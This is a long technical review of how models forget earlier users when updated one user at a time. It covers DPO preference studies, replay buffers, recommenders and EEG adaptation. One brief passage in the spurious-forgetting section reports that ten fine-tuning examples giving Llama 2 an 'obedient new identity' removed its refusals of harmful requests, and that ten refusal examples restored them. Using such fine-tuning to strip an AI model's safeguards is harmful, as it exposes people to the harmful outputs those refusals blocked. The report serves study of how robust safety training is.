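How quickly forgetting falls as tasks accumulate was an open question until 2026. The 2025 paper proved that it falls at least as fast as k^(−1/4) over k tasks. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, proved a rate of 1/k for a 1937 method of solving linear equations, which amounts to learning one equation at a time. This implies the same rate for forgetting. Google's Gemini found the key connection to another branch of mathematics, and ChatGPT then produced the proof.

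Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that average forgetting after k tasks is at most 10D²/k, where D is the distance from the starting weights to w*. The loss in this setting never exceeds D²/2, so the bound is informative only after more than 20 tasks. They also prove a slightly slower rate for classification.

According to *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025), when a learner keeps returning to the same tasks and one linear classifier can separate the data of all of them, sequential training eventually produces a classifier that points in the same direction as one trained on everything together. Cycling through the users several times may therefore recover much of the benefit of joint training, if everyone's data is still available.

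The optimistic theorems don't contradict the geometric weights, because they apply only when one model could serve every user perfectly at the same time. In the one-weight model, users have different best values, so no common solution exists and forgetting never falls to zero. The theorems also don't apply to two users who want replies of different lengths to the same request.

A well-chosen task order might work better than a random one. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested two greedy rules under joint realisability. One picks the task that will move the weights furthest, and the other picks the task with the largest current error. A product team would be following the second rule if it always updated next on the queued user whom the model served worst.

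In experiments on 50 random regression problems and 50 image-classification tasks, greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than random ones. But a single greedy pass fails badly on some specially constructed collections of tasks. On these, the loss never falls below about an eighth of its maximum, however many tasks the learner has seen, whereas under random order it must shrink towards zero. Allowing the greedy rule to revisit tasks removes this failure. So does a hybrid that starts greedy and switches to random order once the updates become small. In the experiments, the hybrid did better than random order but worse than a purely greedy order.

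Both greedy rules tend to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. Cao and colleagues found a small advantage in keeping similar tasks together. When they moved one of two similar tasks from directly after the other to the end of the sequence, backward transfer fell by 0.6 points on scrambled digits and 2.5 points on natural images. Their theory does not settle which order is better, because under it similar tasks should be spread out when a certain factor is below one and grouped when it is above one. That factor includes a multiplier of 4 that comes from inequalities in the proof, not from the training itself.

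Most teams have little control over when people sign up, but those with a backlog of users can shuffle it. This is currently their safest choice because shuffling has guarantees that a single greedy pass lacks. It also makes later updates less likely to overwrite, all at once, what the model learned from users who arrived together and may share a language or device version.

### Erased, or only out of reach?

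A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model has lost what it knew. To test whether knowledge had been lost, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts it had seen. The biographies covered about 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and four other attributes. The researchers next taught the model to answer questions about these people, and then trained it on 20,000 new ones.

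Within the first 150 training steps on the new people, the model's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, researchers trained each saved copy of the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved in the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy saved at the end. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have stored those answers.

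Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. In their account, the early steps undo the model's "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question, but leave the knowledge mostly intact. At the start of the new task, the weight changes that reduced the new loss were opposed to those that reduced the old one. Much of the change was in the bottom layers, those closest to the input.

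The same pattern appeared in an existing chat model, Llama 2. Ten training examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero. Ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

Freezing the bottom layers prevented some of the damage. When the input embeddings and the lowest seven layers were frozen, and training stopped once accuracy on the new people passed 99%, accuracy on the old questions after sequential training was 44%, compared with 11% without freezing. EWC, the regularisation method, reached 13% at best, while replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77%. Freezing is therefore useful when no old data is available, but replay works much better when some is.

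A team could adapt the recovery test to users by briefly retraining a copy of the model on labelled data from a few earlier users and testing it on *other* earlier users. Nobody can guess a fictional person's birthday, but a decoder briefly retrained on five people will read a sixth person better even if it has retained nothing about that person. As a control, the team should give the same retraining to a model that never saw any of the earlier users, and count only the difference between the two models' results as retained knowledge.

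If most of the loss turns out to be spurious, a short recalibration may fix it for many people at once.

### What the cheapest remedies cost

Some models forget little even without a remedy. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, on one task after another. Naive updating caused less than 2% forgetting, and accuracy on old tasks sometimes rose. Methods designed to prevent forgetting added little and often made the results worse, because they restricted learning when there was little forgetting to prevent. The models were updated across tasks rather than users, but the results are a good reason to measure forgetting under naive updating before adding a remedy.

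Where the loss is real, the simplest remedies are smaller steps and fewer of them. In the one-weight model the two are nearly interchangeable, because ρ is approximately e^(−ηhn) and depends on the product of learning rate and step count. Fewer steps also save computing. With ten users and ηh = 0.01, the shares come out as follows:

| Steps per user | Newest user's share | First user's share | Starting weights' share | Cut in newest user's loss |
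|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 87% |
| 30 | 26% | 1.7% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 37% | 18% |

The last column shows the loss of plasticity. Taking ten steps per user gives a fairly even average over the ten people, but each person's own data improves their results only slightly. The starting weights also still account for more than a third of the total, which does a lot of harm if they are random but little if they come from a good population model.

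Interleaving means waiting until several users have supplied data and then training on all of it, shuffled. If ten users share one run of 100 steps, each ends up with an equal 6% of the weight. Training on the next group still reduces each share to 2%. The first user in a group also has to wait for the tenth to supply data, and the shared update fits each user less closely than an individual one would.

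Replay reduces this imbalance by including data from earlier users in each new update. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six batches of facts in turn. When half of each batch's training material came from earlier batches, the model kept 85% of its recall of the first batch after five more updates, compared with 19% without replay. Replay also raised average recall across all six batches from 13% to 31%, about half of what joint training achieved, but the model learned new facts less well.

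Freezing layers protects what they compute but prevents the model from adapting them to a new person. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, compared training all the weights with training only a small part of them on image-classification tasks. On one standard benchmark, freezing reduced forgetting by 0.9 points, from 24.8 to 24.0, and lowered accuracy on the current task from 60.7% to 57.4%. The reduction in forgetting grew to 1.6 points when the tasks shared some categories. On bird photographs corrupted to make the tasks less alike, freezing made forgetting slightly worse. Their theory also predicts that freezing works best when the tasks need similar weights.

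This is encouraging for users who all perform the same task, but the number of layers to freeze still needs testing. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 successive sets of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first set raised the success rate of the edits from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%. For instruction tuning on eight varied tasks, freezing three layers from the start worked best of the settings they tried. They suggest freezing more layers when new data resembles what the model already handles, and one or two when it contains new formats and knowledge.

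He and colleagues automate the choice of how much of the network to train. Their method compares the new task's gradient with the previous task's and trains more of the network when the two conflict. On the benchmark where plain freezing had lowered current-task accuracy by 3.3 points, this method raised it to 67.3%, 6.6 points above training everything, with slightly less forgetting. For a new user, the comparison needs only a small labelled sample and a stored gradient from the previous user, so a team can run it before deciding how much of the model to update.

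## How large the loss is in language models and recommender systems

Naive updating reduced the muscle decoder's accuracy by about a fifth. For language models, image generators and recommenders, studies from 2025 and 2026 report anything from a small gain on earlier data to a loss of 90%. Much of this variation comes from how compatible successive users' wishes are. The first user tends to lose nothing if the second user's data also teaches the model what the first user wanted, but if that data is neutral or contrary to the first user's wishes, the model usually loses part of what it had learned for them.

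Most of these studies simulate their users or replace them with training objectives, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a product's users would lose.

### Training on one preference after another

Developers often use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. For every pair, DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy, called the reference:

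h = log [p(chosen) / p(rejected)] − log [p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ the probability that the reference gives to it. At the start the two models are identical and h is zero. The loss is

−log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant. Reducing the loss raises h, which means that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference.

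When a team runs DPO in stages, the reference model for the second stage is usually the model from the first. The loss then compares the two models only on the new pairs, and no term in it preserves the old preferences.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured how training on a second set of preferences affects what a model learned from the first. On each of four datasets, they trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on one objective and then on another, with up to 9,000 pairs for each, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, and instruction-following and honesty in UltraFeedback.

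Their accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the original Llama does, so 50% means no overall change. The table shows this accuracy for the *first* objective in each sequence. The last column, taken from the run in the opposite order, shows accuracy on that same objective when the model had trained only on the other one.

| Dataset and order | After the first stage | After the second stage | After training on the second objective alone |
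|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
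| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% |

In the five rows where the second objective alone left the first at about 51% or lower (last column), the first objective lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points. In the three rows where the second objective alone raised the first to 73% or more, the first objective held steady or improved.

The one-weight model predicts most of this pattern. Each update moves the weight part of the way towards the value that suits the new data, so performance on the old data moves towards what it would be at that value. A new objective therefore causes forgetting even when it is neutral with respect to the old one. Before updating a model on a new group of users, a team could test for this by training a copy of the *original* model on that group alone and checking whether the copy serves earlier users better than the original does. If it doesn't,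 some forgetting is likely.

Bhandari and colleagues also report the margin, which is the average of βh with the original Llama as the reference. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228. With their β of 0.3, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one fell from a geometric average of about 11 times the original model's odds to about twice. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by only 23.6%. On HelpSteer2, the losses were 6.7% for verbosity and 22.2% for coherence.

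Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two HH-RLHF losses at several points during the second stage and found that they were nearly perpendicular on average. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between −0.007 and +0.028 across all eight runs. This is evidence against direct conflict between the objectives as the main cause of forgetting. The researchers suggest that the weights drift in ways that harm the old preferences indirectly, or that one objective gives a much stronger training signal than the other.

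The near-zero figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The comparison covered only the adapter's weights, at five to eight points per run, and used a single fixed batch of old data. Noise in gradients from small batches pushes the measured cosine towards zero, so the comparison could have missed a moderate conflict.

This experiment uses objectives in place of users, which probably exaggerates the loss that a single new user would cause. Nine thousand pairs that all favour harmlessness are more like data from a large group of like-minded people than from one person, who might supply a few dozen. Bhandari and colleagues also ran each order only once and did not train on both objectives together. Some of the lost helpfulness may therefore result from training for harmlessness in any order, and would also be lost in joint training.

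### Wishes that fit together and wishes that clash

A model can also learn from what users type next, without any labelled pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model as its own teacher, a technique called self-distillation. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method runs the model again on the same answer, this time with the complaint included in the prompt. For each token yᵢ of the answer it computes

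Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's follow-up. Tokens that look worse in hindsight have a negative Aᵢ, and training makes them less likely. If the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, Aᵢ is close to zero and the model barely changes.

In one experiment, a Qwen3-8B model went through 1,500 interactions with simulated users. The researchers introduced three preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each, and chose them so that one answer could satisfy all three. The model kept the first preference while it learned the second and third, without replay or a penalty on weight changes.

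The score in this experiment is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the current model's answers better than those of the checkpoint saved when the preference was introduced. A win rate can miss some forgetting, because a model that easily beats the old checkpoint can get somewhat worse and still win nearly every comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played the users, which may have made the preferences easier to learn than those of real people.

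Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated a user who wanted concise, casual answers for 250 interactions and then switched to wanting detailed, professional ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B model quickly reversed what it had learned. The method should do this when one person changes their mind. If the two halves had come from different people, the same reversal would look like severe forgetting, because the second person would have erased the first's preference.

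In *PROTTT*, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a sequence of users. Their method stores what a model learns about a person in an adapter of about a million weights on a frozen language model. It splits the person's past messages into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens and takes one gradient step on each. The researchers trained the adapter's starting weights on data from other people so that these few steps capture a useful description of the person.

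The method normally gives each person a separate adapter, but to test retention, Park and colleagues trained a single adapter on one person's conversations and then on those of seven others, one person at a time. After each person, they measured the probability the model assigned to a written profile of the first person. This probability rose sharply after training on the first person's conversations, then fell gradually as training continued on the others'. It fell less than when the researchers put all the conversations into the prompt of an unmodified model.

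The test favoured retention in several ways. A language model had screened the eight people for compatible profiles, because the aim was to imitate one person's growing history. Each person's conversations totalled only 2,000 to 9,000 tokens, or about one to five gradient steps. Park and colleagues also measured the probability of a profile's wording, which could hold steady even as the model got worse at using the profile.

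Their comparisons with other methods also show a loss of general ability that a matrix of per-user scores would not record. Ordinary adapters, trained separately on each person's history, lowered the small base model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.4% to 39.7%. With these adapters, 74% of replies to everyday prompts ran to the length limit. The release test should therefore include some general tasks.

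### Personal images, a severe case

A model may forget earlier users' wishes even when they are compatible with later ones. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught four image-generating models 19 personal concepts in turn, such as one user's dog, which the model should be able to draw in new scenes. Each concept came with 6 to 10 photographs and its own identifying word, and all 19 shared one adapter. One user's dog does not conflict with another's, and the identifying word specifies which one to draw.

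Even so, the first concept had almost disappeared by the end. Its score on Q-Align, an automatic measure of whether an image shows what the prompt describes, fell by 84 to 90%. In BAGEL, one of the four models, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.09.

A separate score for image quality fell almost as much in the other three models, by 86 to 91%. In BAGEL it fell by only 43%, because the model still produced plausible pictures of the wrong thing. Similarity to the original photographs fell by 36 to 69%, depending on the model, but a score for how well images matched the prompt's text hardly changed in most cases.

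According to Wang and colleagues, later concepts easily overwrite earlier ones because the model has to learn each concept from a handful of photographs and compress it into a few weights. A preference for short answers draws on distinctions that a language model already makes, whereas the markings on one particular dog are arbitrary and not represented anywhere else in the model. Sequential updating is therefore riskier when a product has to remember facts and faces than when it adjusts a general style.

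The same models forgot much less, an average of 4.7 to 10.4 points, on seven tasks that involved *understanding* images, such as answering questions about medical scans. These tasks had far more training data and drew on features that the models already shared across tasks. The losses were concentrated in tasks where training had helped most. The Chameleon model gained about 45 points on each of three tasks, then lost between 11.5 and 18.3 of those points.

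The loss also depends heavily on which weights an update can change. BAGEL has separate weights for generating and understanding images, and training it on the seven understanding tasks left its personal concepts intact. Chameleon, which uses the same weights for both, lost 16.5 points on Q-Align. BAGEL's 19 concepts still overwrote one another because they shared one adapter.

### When the feedback is wrong

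A model that gets worse after many updates from users may have learned the wrong lessons rather than forgotten what it knew. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small language models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. It included 127 runs, some a year long. In most runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store and was scored from 0 to 100 on the average quality of its purchases.

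When the model trained only on attempts that had truly succeeded, its score rose from 15 to 64 within two weeks and stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. When the model judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, its score peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Adapters designed to protect old learning did not prevent the decline, which also suggests that forgetting was not the main problem.

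Some of the worst failures came from mistaking politeness for approval. In one set of five runs, a separate small model used the user's reactions to select which attempts to learn from, and it classified "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of the runs trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night and never recovered.

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failed attempts.

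Training on correct examples also caused a loss when most of them came from one kind of task. In a customer-service test, a model practised airline and retail tasks and trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded. About three quarters of these came from airline tasks, because the model succeeded at them more often. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested raised its score on airline tasks from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each figure averages three runs on 20 to 40 test tasks, so the airline gain could be noise, but the telecom loss is too large to dismiss easily. A product that learns only from its successes could likewise improve for the users it already serves well and get worse for others.

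These runs do not measure naive updating across people, because every night's training included recent examples from earlier nights and Kongsilp did not compare earlier users with later ones. The stable year also comes from a single run, in which the model mainly had to learn to complete a purchase. For a team whose model is declining, the practical lesson is to inspect a sample of the training data before adding a remedy for forgetting, because replaying bad examples would only preserve what the model learned from them.

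### Recommenders, where some forgetting is useful

A recommender's old data goes out of date because both the world and people's tastes change. Xu, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *EviRec*, studied visits to shops, restaurants and other places in ten American cities. On average, the number of places that dropped out of use from one month to the next was about 14% of the number still active. People who had not appeared in the data before made 36% of visits. A model that retained everything would keep recommending restaurants that had closed.

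Old data kept much of its value, however. Places known at training time accounted for 90% of visits a month later and 76% after eight months. How much a model should forget therefore depends on the product. Lavoura and colleagues suggest that news and social media may need high plasticity, while music and books, which change more slowly, may benefit from stability.

In their test on book reviews, the three algorithms scored as follows (a stability above 1 means that retraining improved results on the old data):

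| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (recommends what similar readers liked) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation (learns a short vector for each reader and book) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 1.008 | 0.276 |

The three algorithms ranked in opposite orders for stability and plasticity, which hints at a trade-off. But the test used one book for each of 1,488 readers, so matrix factorisation's loss of 0.011 amounts to about 16 readers, which could easily be chance. The gap in plasticity between nearest neighbours and the other two is much larger.

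Those scores are for full retraining, whereas Xu and colleagues tested EviRec, a recommender that they updated every month. It predicts which place a person will visit next. For each of five months, they scored the model on a fixed set of queries right after it had learned that month, then scored a later version on the same queries. The retention ratio, which is the later score divided by the earlier one, was 0.999 over all queries and 0.986 for established users who kept coming back.

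This is close to no forgetting, but the updates were not naive. They appear to have included replay, since the researchers describe switching it off for the version they never updated. EviRec also keeps a running record of where people tend to go after each place, stored outside the network's weights. New months add to this record, whereas training on new data can overwrite the weights.

In *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated a language model that recommends items in conversation with a simulated user. After each of six rounds of training, they counted the test sessions in which the model had found the right item before any training but no longer did. On a music dataset, this forgetting rate stayed nearly flat while overall accuracy improved from round to round.

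A flat rate means that losses did not build up, but there may still have been some. The measure also starts from the *untrained* model, so it cannot be used to tell whether round 6 erased something the model had learned from users in round 1. Each round gave the recommending model only 100 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, a fiftieth of the rate Bhandari and colleagues used. Under the one-weight model, updates this small would cause little forgetting with almost any method.

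### Users whom the average hides

The recommender results are least informative about inactive users, whom a model may forget most easily because they supply little data and return after long gaps. Lavoura and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than two interactions in any period, leaving 1,488 of the 2,000 sampled readers. This was reasonable because the test needed data from each reader in every period, but it excluded the readers most likely to have been away for a year.

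EviRec's ratio of 0.999 is an average over queries, so people who go out often count for more. Suppose occasional users make 5% of the queries and start with scores similar to everyone else's. If their score fell by a fifth while everyone else's stayed the same, the overall ratio would be 0.99, within the reported spread of ±0.015. The lower ratio for returning users may reflect a small loss of this kind, although it too is within the spread. None of the three recommender studies reports retention separately for more and less active users.

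Averages hide losses in language models too. When Bhandari and colleagues trained for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs on which the model improved on the original Llama fell from 67% to 57%. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. Even on UltraFeedback, where the average clearly rose in both orders, about a fifth of the pairs ended with a lower margin than before the second stage. If each pair were a user, those users would be worse off despite the higher average.

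The losses may also be largest for the preferences a model had learned best. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the highest margins lost the most, while the quarter with the lowest margins lost nothing on average. Part of this could be a statistical artefact, because pairs that scored high by luck tend to score lower afterwards. But on UltraFeedback the highest quarter gained the most, so luck cannot be the whole explanation.

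A shared model can also drift towards what the majority prefers, which puts users with minority tastes at risk even if the model hasn't forgotten any particular user. To check for both problems, a team can also group earlier users in its release test by activity, time away and how unusual their tastes are. Within each group, it should average over each person's queries first and then over people, so that someone with three visits counts as much as someone with three hundred.

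## Replaying data from earlier users

In naive updating, the loss includes only the current user's errors. Replay adds a sample of earlier users' errors to the loss. Van de Ven and colleagues call replay perhaps the most widely used approach to continual learning.

A team runs it as follows:

1. Choose a buffer size, and store each sample with its label and the identity of the user who supplied it.
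2. At every training step, draw some stored samples at random and add them to the batch of new data.
3. Compute the average loss on each part and minimise L_current + λ L_replay, where λ is the replay weight.
4. Add samples from the current user to the buffer, replacing old ones once it is full.

The buffer can hold raw recordings or smaller representations of them. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares replaying raw samples with replaying the network's intermediate outputs, either at full precision or compressed. Replaying intermediate outputs also saves computation, but the stored outputs stay valid only while the layers that produced them are frozen.

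*Reservoir sampling* is a common way to decide which samples to keep. The first B samples fill a buffer of size B. After that, the nth sample enters with probability B/n and replaces a stored sample chosen at random. After n samples, each one has the same chance, B/n, of being in the buffer. The team doesn't need to know in advance how many users will come.

If every sample has the same chance of being kept in the buffer, a user who recorded ten times as much as another gets about ten times as many places. To avoid this, a team can give each user the same quota. According to *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022), researchers usually balance the buffer in this way, with equal quotas for past tasks or classes. With equal quotas per user, a buffer of 10,000 windows (short stretches of signal) holds about 370 for each of 27 users, but only 10 for each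 of 1,000. If there are twelve gestures to tell apart, 370 windows allow about 30 per gesture, but 10 are too few to include every gesture.

Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a small buffer of old data may be enough to preserve what a model has learned, because learning something new usually takes more training than keeping it.

### How much each user counts

The replay weight determines how the model balances the current user against everyone before. Suppose, as in the one-weight model, that every user's loss is quadratic with the same curvature, and that the buffer holds equal amounts of data from each earlier user. If training continues until the combined loss stops falling, the current user's share of the final weight is 1/(1 + λ), and each of the K − 1 earlier users has a share of

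λ / [(1 + λ)(K − 1)]

With λ = 0.5 and 27 users, the current user gets two thirds of the total weight and each earlier user gets about 1.3%. In the earlier example with 100 steps per user, naive updating gave the newest user a similar share, 63%, so replay at this setting does little to reduce the current user's advantage. Its benefit is that it divides the rest equally among earlier users, so the first user counts as much as the twenty-sixth instead of having almost no weight.

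A larger λ protects earlier users better but limits how much the model can adapt. The last column of this table is for a model that starts the update at the average of the earlier users' best values.

| Replay weight λ | Current user's share | Share of each of 26 earlier users | Cut in current user's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.3% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 3.1% | 36% |
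| 26 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7% |

Treating all users equally requires λ = K − 1, which is 26 here and 999 for a thousand users. The update is then effectively joint training, and the newest user gets little personalization. This trade-off, like forgetting itself, is milder in real networks than in the one-weight model.

The number of stored samples drawn per step does not affect the weight of replay in this formula, because each part of the loss is an average. Drawing 32 stored samples instead of 16 only makes the replay gradient less noisy. If a team averages the loss over the whole mixed batch, the share of stored samples sets the weight. For example, 16 stored samples in a batch of 48 have the same effect as λ = 0.5.

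If λ stays at 0.5 as users accumulate, each earlier user's share shrinks to about 0.03% by the thousandth user. Together these shares still make up a third of the total, so replay continues to protect whatever the earlier users have in common, but it does little to protect a trait that only one of them has.

### Replay on the muscle decoder

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used these settings on their sequence of 27 wearers, with a 10,000-window buffer filled by reservoir sampling, 16 stored windows per step and λ = 0.5. They also added slight random noise to the replayed windows. They tested two recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step: the LSTM, a standard design from 1997, and the HGRN, a more recent design that needed about a third fewer weights.

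| Network and method | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN, naive updating | 64.4% | 17.6 |
| HGRN, replay | 76.3% | 4.3 |
| HGRN, EWC | 64.1% | 16.8 |
| LSTM, naive updating | 62.7% | 21.2 |
| LSTM, replay | 75.7% | 5.8 |
| LSTM, EWC | 68.1% | 16.2 |

Replay removed about three quarters of the forgetting in both networks. The figures are averages of three runs, and final accuracy with replay varied by only about a point between runs, much less than the gain of 12 to 13 points. EWC helped the LSTM somewhat but did not help the HGRN, because a penalty strong enough to hold the weights in place also stopped the network from learning.

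Replay reduced plasticity only slightly. Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy right after the model was updated on each wearer's data. For the HGRN, this estimate is about 81% with naive updating and 80% with replay. For the LSTM, it is about 83% and 81%, respectively.

Replay worked at least as well when the researchers added new gestures for one person at a time. Forgetting fell from about 24 points to about 2, and final accuracy rose from 66–68% to 82–83%. They suggest forgetting was lower here than across wearers because the sequence had only three stages.

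Most of these runs used summary features of the signal, such as its average size and how often it crosses zero. This made the buffer smaller, because a window of features has 500 numbers, compared with 2,000 in the raw signal. The whole buffer still took up about 20 megabytes, roughly 15 times the size of the HGRN. The features improved accuracy across wearers with every method, but replay helped more. An LSTM with replay on raw signals reached 71.8%, compared with 62.7% for naive updating on features.

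When the researchers presented the windows from a wearer's recording in their original order, the network collapsed into predicting a single gesture. These recordings contain long stretches of rest, so many consecutive batches push the network towards predicting "rest". Shuffling the windows prevented the collapse, but the researchers also had to reset the network's internal memory for each batch. Carrying memory over between unrelated windows limited training accuracy to 68–76%, instead of the usual 94–95%. A team should therefore check its shuffling before blaming poor results on forgetting.

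The study ran offline on one public dataset, so it cannot show how well replay works when electrodes shift during the day or when wearers change their movements in response to the decoder's mistakes.

### When new users supply no labels

The muscle decoder learned from labelled gestures, but a patient who sleeps with electrodes on the scalp provides hours of signal and no labels. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BrainUICL*, adapted EEG models to a stream of such people. They first trained a model on labelled recordings from a group of volunteers, and then carried out these steps for each new person:

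1. Copy the current model and train the copy on the new person's signal by having it predict later stretches from earlier ones, which needs no labels.
2. Use the copy to label the recording, and keep only *pseudo-labels* to which it gives a probability above 0.9.
3. Fine-tune the main model for ten passes on these samples. Match each batch with an equally large batch of stored data, of which 80% comes from the original volunteers, with true labels, and 20% from people adapted to since, with pseudo-labels.
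4. Every two passes, apply a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the stored data close to those from two passes earlier.
5. Label the person's recording again with the updated model, and store the samples that it labels with a probability above 0.9.

The method updates the model very cautiously on new people, giving the loss on a new person a weight of 0.01 and the loss on the stored data a weight of 1, which corresponds to a λ of 100. Once new people outnumber the original volunteers, the weight for the ith person shrinks in proportion to 1/i. Treating users equally requires the same kind of decline.

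Zhou and colleagues tested the method on sleep staging, emotion recognition and imagined movement, with about 100 people in each dataset. For the 49 new people in the sleep data, average accuracy was 65.1% with the original model, 72.8% with the model just before it adapted to each person, and 75.1% afterward. More than three quarters of the gain therefore came before the model was updated on that person's data. The emotion data followed the same pattern, with accuracies of 24.2%, 38.9% and 40.3%. Some of this early gain may come from further training on the labelled volunteers, since the model's accuracy on them also rose in both datasets.

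Accuracy on held-out users also rose on all three datasets, for example from 72.0% to 74.1% on the sleep dataset. The paper gives no separate figure for how well the final model performs on the users it adapted to first.

Tests with other buffers show how much the true labels matter. Accuracy on new people in the sleep data fell from 75.1% to 72.6% when all the replayed data had pseudo-labels, and to 74.3% when it had only true labels. Accuracy was 71.2% with plain reservoir sampling over everyone's data and 70.5% when the buffer kept only the most recent samples. Reservoir sampling probably did poorly partly because the share of true labels in the buffer shrinks with every new person, which keeping that share fixed at 80% prevents.

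If the model's confidence were accurate, a confidence threshold of 0.9 would limit errors to one label in ten. But confidence is least reliable for people with unusual signals, and once wrong labels for their data are in the buffer, the model trains on them again in every later update.

### Choosing whom to replay

In *SPICED* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the same research group later changed which earlier users the model learns from. The method keeps a record for each person with their data, a saved model and links to people with similar signals. When someone new arrives, it ranks the earlier people and selects the top 15. The ranking depends partly on similarity to the new person, but mostly on the average strength of the earlier person's links. The method replays data from these 15 people and starts the new person's model from a weighted average of their saved models, so a bad update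 on the previous person doesn't automatically carry over.

After each adaptation, the method increases link strength by 30%, up to a limit, for the people whose data it used. It also weakens all links over time, so people whose data is rarely useful gradually drop out of replay.

This helped most where the older method failed. In one split of the emotion data, half of the people had labels, and the initial model scored 43.4% on the other half without adapting. BrainUICL lowered this to 20.2%, and four other adaptation methods also ended between 19 and 24%. SPICED reached 48.9%, but EWC, which stores no recordings, reached 48.7%. On sleep and imagined movement, SPICED and BrainUICL were usually within a point of each other, but SPICED led by 5.7 points when only 10% of the people in the sleep data had labels. Because adapting without labels can make a model worse, a team that does it should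 compare the result with the unadapted model.

SPICED takes about four minutes and 44 to 54 megabytes of storage per person, or around 50 gigabytes for a thousand people. Because it keeps a model for each person, a returning user could go back to their own with nothing forgotten. The published results give each person's accuracy only at the time the model was adapted to them.

### Compressing the buffer

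*Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* keeps BrainUICL's procedure but stores less of each recording. Its method, ADaCoRe, finds moments with strong rhythms or sudden events and stores them exactly, up to a limit of 5 or 10% of the recording. It stores the rest at a lower sampling rate, after filtering out frequencies that the lower rate would distort. For replay, it restores the recording to its original length and puts the exact copies of those moments back in.

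| Dataset | Buffer size relative to BrainUICL | Accuracy on current users, BrainUICL | Accuracy on current users, ADaCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | about 15% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| Emotion recognition | about 10% | 40.3% | 55.6% |
| Imagined movement | about 5% | 48.4% | 61.7% |

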